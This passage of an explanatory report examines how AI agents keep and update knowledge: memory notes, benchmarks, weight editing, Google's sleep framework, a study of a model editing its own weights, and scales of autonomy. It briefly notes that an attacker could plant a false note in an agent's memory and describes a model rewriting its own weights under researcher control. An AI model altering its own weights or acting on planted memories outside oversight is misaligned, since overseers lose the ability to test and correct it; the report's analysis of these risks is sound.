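Opening the airline's page takes a few seconds, so the agent should check it. If the page and the note disagree, the agent should follow the page. Tablan and colleagues gave their agents the same instruction, with the company's policy documents taking precedence over memory in any conflict. This works for rules that somebody else publishes, but not for the traveller's dislike of tight connections, for which the only source is the traveller.

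Always following the newest rule can also be wrong. The new charge might apply only to tickets bought after 1 November, so the old note would still be correct if the traveller bought this ticket in October. *PACMI* therefore keeps old notes as history. It also records which notes depend on which others, since the agent may have saved "Choose partner flights when they arrive earlier", which was good advice only while those flights were free.

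Current models often miss such connections. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new evidence undermines something an agent has stored. The scenarios test whether the agent detects that a belief is outdated, rejects a question that assumes the old belief, and applies the new one without a reminder. In the airline case, a question that assumes the old belief would be "Which free partner flight is best?" Models often accepted the outdated assumption in such questions, and had trouble recognizing that a change in one fact invalidated related notes.

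Spark's protection for verified rules could make this case worse. It stops one bad experience from damaging a good rule, but it would also stop the agent from editing the airline note after the rule changed. The store would contain both the old rule and a separate note about the conflict until a background job reconciled them.

Another approach is to let notes fade. Pattichis and Dovrolis propose a memory called Memini, which stores links between concepts, such as this airline and free partner seats. Each link has a fast strength $w_f$, which search uses, and a hidden slow strength $w_s$:

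$$\frac{dw_f}{dt} = -\frac{w_f}{\tau_f} + C(w_s - w_f) + I(t), \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = -\frac{w_s}{\tau_s} + C(w_f - w_s)$$

When a new document mentions both concepts, $I(t)$ raises the fast strength. Without further mentions, this strength soon falls because $\tau_f$ is much shorter than $\tau_s$. Repeated mentions gradually raise the slow strength, which then supports the fast one through the coupling $C$, so the link lasts.

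Memini is an early design and has so far had only one small test, on a stream of Wikipedia documents. It has two drawbacks for the traveller. Its equations contain no term for contradiction, so the day after the airline changes its rule, the old link is almost as strong as before. Also, a fact the traveller mentioned once, such as a nut allergy, would fade even though it is still true and important.

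### What agents gained from experience

Tablan and colleagues tested whether an agent with fixed weights could learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces. Their agents handled each of 97 customer requests at a simulated bank four times, with a newly simulated customer each time. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, so memory could help only by adding something beyond lookup. One group had no memory, a second learned after each task only whether it had succeeded, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

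| Success rate per attempt | No memory | Told only pass or fail | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Mistral Large solved 22 tasks that it never solved without memory.

These large gains came from meeting the same situation again. The agents' first attempts at later tasks went no better than without memory, even though the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The agents learned to handle particular requests, but the test showed no sign that they got better at banking in general. They also always received correct, immediate feedback, which real owners can't guarantee.

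*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning carries over from one problem to the next. Each of its six tasks contains a hidden pattern. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and should need fewer queries as it works out what the labels mean. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

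A strong model can score well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system with and without its history. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the history delivered:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an agent averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25% (0.15 of a possible 0.60). The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4%. It had no special memory, only the full record of its earlier work in the context window.

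Dedicated memory systems did no better than the full record. With GPT-5.4, the full record gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 20.2% for Mem0, 7.8% for notes the model wrote for itself, and 8.6% for ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons. Mem0 had a lower overall score than the full record despite the similar gain. ACE was the most expensive, at about $63 a run against $18 for the full record. The comparison favours the full record, though, because each task had only 12 to 120 problems. A personal agent's history after a year would not fit in any context window, so the agent would need some form of memory.

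The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews fixes to a chip design, tests them, and eventually writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments and finishing 23.3% of the tasks.

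Agents that received feedback and a second try passed a median of 5.3 percentage points more assignments than agents with one try. Despite what the benchmark's name may suggest, this difference measures the value of feedback and another attempt, not of memory. The researchers note that isolating the effect of memory would require running the same agents again and wiping their notes before each task. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, with 500 subtasks that agents do both in sequence and independently.

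The marking is also strict, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass an assignment, and assignments have about 27 on average. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently, would pass only 44% of assignments. The low scores therefore show that long professional jobs are hard for agents, but they are weak evidence of how much agents learn.

### Where memory made agents worse

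In tests by Asawa and colleagues, memory sometimes lowered the score. Sonnet 4.6 scored 317 at poker without memory and 115 with its own notes. But on sales forecasting, the same kind of notes raised its score from 4.3 to 10.1, the best result on that task. An owner could not have predicted from one task whether notes would help with the other.

Some agents overreacted to recent feedback. After one agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, it forecast sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. When the next round of feedback indicated the opposite, the agent forecast growth from 321 to 580. Other agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

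Old preferences often caused errors in *PersonaMem-v3*. When a short-term interest had expired, GPT-5.5 still used it in 25.7% of cases with text notes and in 51.4% with Mem0. For example, it might keep bringing up a cruise the user was no longer planning. Agents that searched the records themselves used expired interests in 37% to 40% of cases. They could find the evidence but often failed to judge whether it still applied.

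A wrong note can also do more damage than a wrong answer, because later runs read it. An agent that wakes every half hour starts 336 runs a week, and any of them might use the note. If one acts on it and nothing obvious goes wrong, the agent may save a second note that seems to confirm the first. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that errors spread this way when a store grows without limits. An attacker could also plant such a note on purpose.

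An agent can get worse at booking flights as its memory store grows, even when every note is true. Suppose search returns ten notes and the store contains 40 about rebooking. The note about the traveller's tight connections may rank eleventh, in which case it never reaches the model. Deleting old notes helps, but a person or program has to decide which ones matter.

Notes that suit one model can also harm another. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash swap the user profiles they had written, then measured how well each model avoided unnecessary or intrusive personal remarks. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's profiles, while Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's. The size of GPT-5.5's loss is uncertain because it is given as 8.4 points in the paper's text but 4.7 in its chart.

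Tablan and colleagues found the opposite when they swapped their two models' stored notes. Mistral Large's score rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, higher than with its own. Sonnet 5's score rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes. The type of note may explain the difference. Spark's notes were short rules based on known correct answers, while the profiles were loose descriptions of a person, which leave more to interpretation.

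The company behind an agent will replace its model every few months, so anyone who keeps an agent for long will have a new model using notes that an earlier one wrote. Keeping the original records as well would let the new model write its own notes.

### Remembering is further along than improving

Storing a fact the user has stated and reading it back is a mature capability. Dots and Muse both offer it to ordinary customers, and databases rarely lose text. Agents are only partly able to use the right fact or preference and drop it when it expires, so a user who has changed their mind still has to check whether the agent has registered the change. Plain text notes make this easier because the owner can read them and delete outdated lines.

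Agents' ability to improve at tasks through memory is also partial, but less developed. Products such as Codex and Claude Code can save skills, and OpenAI advertises that Dots learn from feedback, though there seem to be no published tests of how much Dots improve. Most of the systems tested here used models that have since been replaced, so current agents may well do better. The evidence of improvement is strongest for situations that recur and come with reliable feedback. If an agent rebooks a cancelled flight badly and its owner corrects it, the owner can reasonably expect it to do better the next time that airline cancels a flight, but has little reason yet to expect better hotel bookings.

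## Updating knowledge by changing the model itself

A note about the airline's new $180 charge helps only if the harness finds it and puts it into the context. The alternative is to change the model's weights until the model gives the right price without a note. The price would then take up no space in the context window, and the agent wouldn't have to search for it.

Ordinary training changes weights in small steps. Software gives the model an example and measures the error in its output as a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

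$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step a huge number of times before they release a model, and normally freeze the weights afterward.

### How new training overwrites old knowledge

A model with three weights is enough to show the main problem. Suppose it predicts that, after a cancellation, airline A charges $s + a$ for a partner seat and airline B charges $s + b$. Both predictions use the weight $s$. Both airlines actually charge nothing, and all three weights are zero, so both predictions are right.

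Airline A then starts charging $180, and a developer trains the model on that fact alone. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the same for $s$ and $a$, so both weights rise by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step raises each by 45, and the prediction for airline A becomes $90. After more steps, both weights settle at 90 and the prediction reaches the correct $180. But the prediction for airline B is now $90, even though airline B has changed nothing and was not in the training data.

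The model could have stored both facts. With $s = 60$, $a = 120$ and $b = -60$, it would predict $180 and $0, and training would have found these values if the developer had also included airline B's price. Mixing old material into new training therefore helps, but the developer has to keep that material and pay to train on it again.

A language model stores a very large number of facts and skills in the same weights. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier. They called this catastrophic interference, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

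In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) took four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 facts that had changed between each copy and the next. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. One training method, self-distillation, is supposed to protect old knowledge by pulling the model towards its own earlier answers. Even so, the model's score for unchanged facts fell with this method from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three rounds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers.

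### Why deployed assistants keep their weights frozen

Cost, as well as forgetting, makes it hard to keep a model up to date. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a model on an enlarged collection of text works but costs too much to do often.

Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so private copies for 10 million users would need 540 million gigabytes. A shared model needs far fewer copies because each one can process requests from many people at once.

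Sharing a model creates a privacy problem if its weights change during use. If a company trained the shared model on the traveller's conversations, the model might reveal a detail of the trip to another user. Training spreads a fact over many weights, so the traveller couldn't delete it the way they can delete a line from a notes file.

Safety tests are another reason not to change the weights after every conversation, because the results apply only to the version the company tested. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for comparing deployed AI systems, warn that a model update can silently change behaviour that somebody had already checked. If the weights changed after every conversation, the test results would soon apply to a model nobody was using.

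Abbas and colleagues also argue that an assistant has to learn on several timescales. It should remember a preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week, and keep the abilities its developers checked last month. They don't think weight changes should handle all of these. They call the weights "a poor place to put operational truth" such as a supplier's return policy, which changes often. The airline's rebooking rule is the same kind of fact.

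### Smaller changes than retraining

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by changing less of the model. The most precise method edits a single fact. Inside the model, a matrix of weights $W$ turns one list of numbers, $k$, into another, $Wk$. Suppose $k$ represents airline A's partner seats and $Wk$ carries the information that they are free. According to the summary by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, editing methods first use gradients to find a list $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer. They then write it into chosen layers with a formula. The simplest formula of this kind is

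$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, so the edit works for airline A. For another input $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $k^{\top}k'$, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. Airline B's partner seats probably have a similar representation, so the edit would affect them too. Published methods use more careful formulas to limit this side effect. Even a perfect edit might leave related knowledge unchanged, and stored notes have the same weakness.

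Another method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The best-known version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces $W$ with

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An add-on of rank 32, meaning that $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. At that ratio, an add-on for the 54-gigabyte model would take up less than one gigabyte. Each user could have a private one, and the company could remove it to get the original model back. While the add-on is active, though, it can still interfere with what the model knew before.

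Test-time training updates the model during use by training it on the material it is working with. Some versions discard the change after each input. In tests by Harrington and colleagues, one such method stayed close to the untrained model, which makes sense because it carried nothing forward. SEAL keeps its changes. It first uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results, to teach the model to write useful training examples. The model then reads a new passage and writes examples from it, and ordinary gradient training on those examples updates the weights.

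### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's "sleep" framework combines add-on weights with training on examples the model has written. Google announced it on 27 October 2026 in *The sleep framework*, although a version of the underlying paper had been public since September 2025.

The framework uses a model with several blocks of memory that update at different speeds. A fast block takes in new material quickly but soon overwrites it, while a slow block changes rarely. A sleep phase starts just before a fast block is due to change. During this phase the model receives no new outside data, and the software does the following:

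1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, until the model with the changed fast block gives much the same outputs as the model did before the change.
4. It applies the change and clears any add-on weights that earlier sleep phases had put in the fast block.

Step 3 moves the fast block's old content into the slower block before the software overwrites it. The slower block's existing weights stay frozen, so the transfer can't overwrite them.

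In the second part, "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The software switches on a random part of the network to make the material more varied. It then picks the most promising samples and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the samples that improve the copy's test score.

Behrouz and colleagues tested whether this stores new facts in the weights. They trained the model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without providing the passages again.

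| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Training directly on the passages taught the model almost nothing it could use. Most of the improvement came from the practice material, and the dreaming stage builds on SEAL, so the advantage over SEAL was only two or three points.

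The evidence on forgetting is more encouraging. In another test, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages that were not in its training data. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. A version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

These experiments used small models, with up to 8 billion weights in the main comparisons. Dreaming also needs a test to show which samples helped, and a new airline rule does not come with one. The results are not good enough to replace notes for storing a single fact. Even the full system answered fewer than half the questions, although the answers were in the passages. Saving the passage and reading it again would be simpler and probably far more accurate.

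### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, people design the procedure that changes the weights. Fan and colleagues tested whether a model could work out a change for itself. Their November 2026 experiments used Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace most of its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocked gradients and training programs, so the model had to write every change as code.

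Edits were tested by running the original and edited versions of the model on the same problems with the same random seeds, which reduced the role of luck. The model could also read its own hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

In the first session that produced an improvement, 80.5% of the model's starting answers ran into a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the answers that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it often failed to stop. It compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in its late layers. Its tests showed that these edits mostly made things worse, so it moved to layer 8. There it used 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers to calculate a direction $u$ separating the two groups, and weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices:

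$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems the model had not seen in any session. Each version answered every problem eight times, now with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

The researchers then let the model compare up to four edits at once and added a final check on practice problems the model could not otherwise use. In five of the next eight sessions, the model submitted no edit. The other three produced accuracies of 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first is too close to 57.2% to count as an improvement, but the other two are clear gains. The best edit, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points, only added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers lose earlier information faster, so its long reasoning gets stuck less often.

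Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions, which is true of the version in use at each point. But the sessions did not build on one another. Each started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The final check compared a new edit with the original model, not with the edit it would replace. If three edits of different quality arrived in random order, each would be better than the last in one case out of six. The experiment therefore shows that the model can sometimes find a good edit, but not that improvements accumulate.

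### Repairing a damaged copy

The same researchers also made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. They then asked the undamaged model to find and repair the fault, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

The model compared the largest weight in each matrix it examined with that matrix's median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, and the ratio did not exceed about 162 in any other. The model then limited extreme weights to 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had lowered it overall.

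The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written maths problems. Across six image tests, it raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

This is impressive debugging, but it is less like self-repair than it sounds, because an undamaged model did the reasoning. The fault was also unusually easy to see. Weaker noise had barely affected the model, so the researchers used noise strong enough to leave very large weights.

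Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit at all. The 4-billion model broke its copy in every test and withdrew its changes only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Neither of the larger two repaired its damaged copy.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The repair task supports this best because all four sizes worked under similar conditions, though each had only one attempt. The comparison is weaker for the task of changing the models' own weights. When the largest model had the same 16,384-token limit as the others, it also failed to improve itself, though it detected the failure and withdrew its edit. Its successful sessions used shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

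### New knowledge or a repaired fault?

The 6.6-point gain could mean that the model had learned some mathematics or that it had become better at using what it already knew. The share of answers that ran out of tokens helps to distinguish between these explanations. An answer counts as correct only if the model finishes its reasoning within the token limit, so dividing accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives the accuracy of finished answers.

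| Version | Ran out of tokens (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| Edit from session 8 | 26.1 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

The edited models finished more often, but their finished answers were right about as often as before, as the last column shows. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited version stopped and gave the correct answer. These results are strong evidence that the edits removed a fault and did not add knowledge.

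Removing a fault can still be very useful. The improvement stays in the weights and needs no extra instructions in the context, and some of what people call skill is knowing when to stop. But a change of 0.5 to one setting across 48 layers can't store a new fact, such as an airline now charging $180. The experiment did not test whether a model could write a new fact into itself this way. The established methods for editing facts use gradients, which the researchers had blocked.

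### Are notes enough?

If a model can keep what it needs in notes, there may be little reason to change its weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "in-context learning" a misnomer if learning requires a permanent change to the system, because text in the context leaves the model unchanged. But an agent consists of a model and a harness, and saving a note permanently changes the agent even if the weights stay fixed. The definition of learning therefore does not settle whether notes or weight updates work better.

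Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches directly. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a financial database. Tasks in the same environment had much in common, so experience from one could help with the next. They scored the agent on each task before it learned from that task.

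Some versions of the agent kept records of earlier attempts in the context. Others updated a LoRA add-on, and some did both. The more successful update rule, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent makes 16 attempts at a task. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the update depends on how this compares with the average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each success 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The other rule, SDPO, trains the model to imitate a version of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback.

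| Average success (%) | Frozen weights | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts in context | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Best way of keeping earlier attempts | 49.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

Placing records in the context raised success by about 21 points, compared with about 8 for the best weight updates alone. Adding GRPO to the best context method raised success by only another 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the averages.

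The records gave agents information about how the environment worked. Agents with records spent less time exploring, but they also skipped checks. The weight updates seem to have made agents more careful. In one task, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In the example shown, the agent with records alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. The agent that also used GRPO worked out the correct share of $29.75 and verified its requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for records alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

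GRPO would be hard to use for the traveller because it needs 16 attempts at the same task, each with a fresh start and a reliable score. A programmer's agent can try a repair 16 times and run the tests each time, but a traveller's agent can't buy 16 seats to compare them.

Harrington and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They compared eight methods and found that changing only the prompt was insufficient in most of the settings they tested. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A prompt-rewriting method called GEPA improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three.

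Yet self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts in the Wikipedia test. There, GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 in the last round, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO made some gains on new facts and did less damage to knowledge of old ones, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, a task with noisy rewards. No method was best throughout, so the choice depends on what has changed.

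Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as memory. Harrington and colleagues tested prompts and playbooks that the software rewrites as it goes, which can delete old material. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept records of whole attempts, though they had to leave some out because space was limited. In the Wikipedia test, the prompt-based methods also could not open the current article, whereas a real agent would. Even in the study by Harrington and colleagues, a playbook helped in the setting closest to a personal agent's work, where each step in a web app depended on earlier ones. On three-step jobs, it raised a model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

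The case for notes and lookup is therefore much stronger for facts that change and for personal preferences. Updating the weights has a better case for habits that are hard to write down, such as checking a result before submitting it, and that case may grow as an agent's experience outgrows its context. The tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues had only 21 to 44 tasks per environment. In the longest series, GRPO alone scored 33.1% and the best context method alone scored 32.7%, which slightly favours weight updates but is too small a difference to prove anything. Both groups used small models, and larger ones might give different results.

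### When a company retrains every night

Suppose a company collects its users' conversations each day, retrains its model overnight, and releases the new weights every morning. Airline A introduces its charge on Monday, hundreds of travellers mention it, and on Tuesday the assistant can report it without any user having typed in a correction or installed anything. The company is updating the assistant's knowledge, though the assistant may seem to be doing so itself.

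Such an update involves at least three decisions: what to learn from, when to train and whether to keep the result. If employees choose the conversations, schedule the training and approve the release, the company is updating the assistant, much as it would update any other software. The assistant then has no control over its own knowledge, even though the user sees the same result as if it had made those decisions itself.

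The case is harder to classify if the company automates all three steps. A program selects the conversations, training starts on a schedule, and the new model is released if it passes a fixed set of tests. People wrote the selection rules and the tests, but nobody chose to teach the model about airline A. The company's product would then update itself in a reasonable sense, but the traveller's agent would not, because it could not decide that something from its own work was worth learning.

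In the self-editing experiment, the model diagnosed the problem, designed the edit and decided whether to submit it. But the researchers chose the practice problems, told the model to reduce the answers it was losing, and started every session. So the model controlled much more of the update than it would in nightly retraining, but not all of it.

Nightly retraining would also suit the traveller poorly. If the airline introduced the charge on Monday and cancelled the flight at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the new weights might not be ready, while the airline's web page would already show the price. Retraining is better for lasting patterns that many users share, such as agents repeatedly filling in a booking form wrongly.

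### No widely available assistant seems to do this

None of the personal agents covered so far appears to change its own weights while people use it. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Claude Cowork and Codex as using saved memories and skills, and all 17 agent set-ups in its tests ran on frozen weights. Google Research wrote in October 2026 that language models remain largely static once deployed. OpenAI describes Dots as learning from feedback, which could mean saving notes just as easily as changing weights. Companies do not publish everything about their systems, so there may be exceptions they have not disclosed.

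By the standard used here, agents still lack the ability to update their own weights. Developers routinely update weights when they release new models, and that process is mature, but people run it. A skilled owner could build a home-made version from existing parts by running an open model, saving its successful work, and scheduling a job that trains a LoRA add-on every night. The owner would still have to check each morning that the model had not forgotten something else, and no product seems to do this reliably for ordinary users.

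## Whether the three capacities amount to full autonomy

Suppose the traveller's agent has everything described so far. It wakes itself at 2:20 a.m., can reach both the airline and the traveller, and keeps its own notes on fares and preferences. It is tempting to call this agent fully autonomous, and the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. An agent is fully autonomous if no step of its work needs a person.
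2. With scheduling, nobody has to start the work.
3. With remote access, nobody has to be in a particular place for the work to happen.
4. With self-updating knowledge, nobody has to tell the agent what has changed.
5. So an agent with all three capacities is fully autonomous.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. It also needs the unstated premise that an agent depends on people only for starting, place and knowledge.

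### Testing the premises

The first premise depends on what "needs" means. An agent may need a person because it can't do a step well, because it isn't allowed to do the step alone, or because somebody has to pay for the server. If all of these count, human employees aren't autonomous either, since they depend on employers, banks and landlords. If an agent needs a person only when it gets stuck, one that never asks for help is fully autonomous even if it always buys the wrong ticket. The premise is most plausible if it means the agent can finish its work to an acceptable standard without a person's judgement, approval or corrections along the way.

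The premise about scheduling is the best supported, because timers work. But once a timer starts an agent, the agent has to choose what to do, and the Proactivity-Gym results showed that agents still make that choice unreliably.

The premise about remote access is true from when the owner sets up the connections until a login expires. The premise about knowledge is the weakest of the four. Agents can look up a current rule and save what they find, but they often keep using outdated preferences, and no widely available assistant seems to update its own weights.

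Engineers may well give AI assistants scheduling, remote access and self-updating knowledge, but these three capacities would still not amount to full autonomy. To book a flight, for example, an agent also has to judge which flight is best, and somebody has to authorize it to pay.

### A thermostat, a long-running agent and a drafter

Some thermostats start the heating without being asked or needing approval, let their owners control them by phone, and learn the household's routine. They have a simple version of all three capacities, but they can't do unrelated tasks such as rebooking a flight.

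An agent that works for days from a single prompt can do far more than a thermostat. OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached this goal. But if researchers hand such a system every task, it never starts anything itself.

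In the third case, the agent has all three capacities but may only draft proposals. It finds the cancellation at 2:20, compares the later flights with the noon meeting, and leaves a proposal for the traveller to read at 6:15. It can't buy the seat, even if it has picked the right flight.

| | Starts itself | Can do open-ended work | May act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
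| Agent working for days from one prompt | No | To a degree | Yes |
| Agent with all three capacities that may only draft | Yes | To a degree | No |

Each case has two of the three properties but lacks the third, so triggering, competence and permission are separate. In practice they tend to go together, because people give more freedom to agents that do good work.

Triggers and permissions are also much easier to change than competence. An owner can make the long-running agent start itself by adding a scheduled task, and can let the drafter buy tickets by changing a setting, but no setting will enable a thermostat to plan a trip. Oh and colleagues stress that proactive help doesn't require a better model, since the same model can use otherwise idle computing time.

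### Where an always-on assistant falls on published scales

Researchers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and mentions the better-known levels of driving automation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role. The last column applies the levels to the cancelled flight.

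| Level | User's role | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The traveller plans the search, and the agent helps on request or suggests steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the traveller can take over the agent's part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks about preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to pay |
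| L5 | Observer | The traveller can read a log or switch the agent off, and nothing else |

Muse and Dots are around L4 for most errands, because they work alone and stop before consequential steps. OpenAI's planned activity view, which would let owners redirect a Dot's background work, is closer to L3. An L5 agent gives its user no control except an emergency off-switch, so neither product can be at L5 while its owner can give it feedback, however capable it becomes.

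This scale doesn't measure whether an agent starts work on its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and their example of an L5 agent begins with an ordinary question about generative AI and the US economy. An agent could therefore reach the top level without any scheduling. The drafter is hard to place because it carries out nothing without approval, which fits L1, but it also does the planning, which L1 leaves to the user.

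*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, covers two other scales. On the first, from Morris and colleagues, a level 2 system is a "consultant" that takes a substantive role only when a person invokes it, and a level 3 system is a co-equal collaborator. An always-on assistant is past level 2 because events other than a person's request can also trigger it, but it has less than an equal part in setting goals. The second scale runs from level 1, a system that can do one automated task, to level 5, a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. An always-on assistant has reached at least level 2, a range of automated tasks, but is clearly short of level 5. According to *Defining AI Agents*, no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet.

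*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) ranks artificial agents from L0, which is like hard-coding a task, to L5, which is full autonomy in all conditions. An L3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a person. An always-on assistant that searches freely but asks before an unusual purchase fits L3 fairly well.

*Continual Learning Exam* instead ranks agents by how much they control their own learning. A T1 agent follows fixed rules about what it learns from and when. A T2 agent makes those decisions itself, a T3 agent can do so in unfamiliar fields, and a T4 agent can design research to answer a question somebody gives it. Only a T5 agent also chooses its own research goals. Current systems such as Claude Cowork and Codex are at T1, with early signs of T2. The same assistant can therefore be at the second-highest level of one scale and the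 lowest level of another.

### Goals, identity, money and upkeep

The traveller's agent can work out that it needs to book a flight arriving before noon, but it didn't decide that the meeting was worth attending. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. As of September, people still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. Very little of the text produced by OpenAI's coding agents was high-level planning.

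An assistant can reasonably depend on people for its goals, since an owner who wants to get to a meeting has little use for an agent with other plans. Few people would therefore want to buy an agent that is fully autonomous in the strictest sense. Even for L5, Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better argument for it where user involvement makes the results worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

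An AI agent also depends on people in a more practical way, for legal identity. The ticket and the contract with the airline are in the traveller's name. An agent generally can't open a bank account, sign a contract or be sued in its own name. A company could hold an account for an agent to use, but people would still own the company and be responsible for it.

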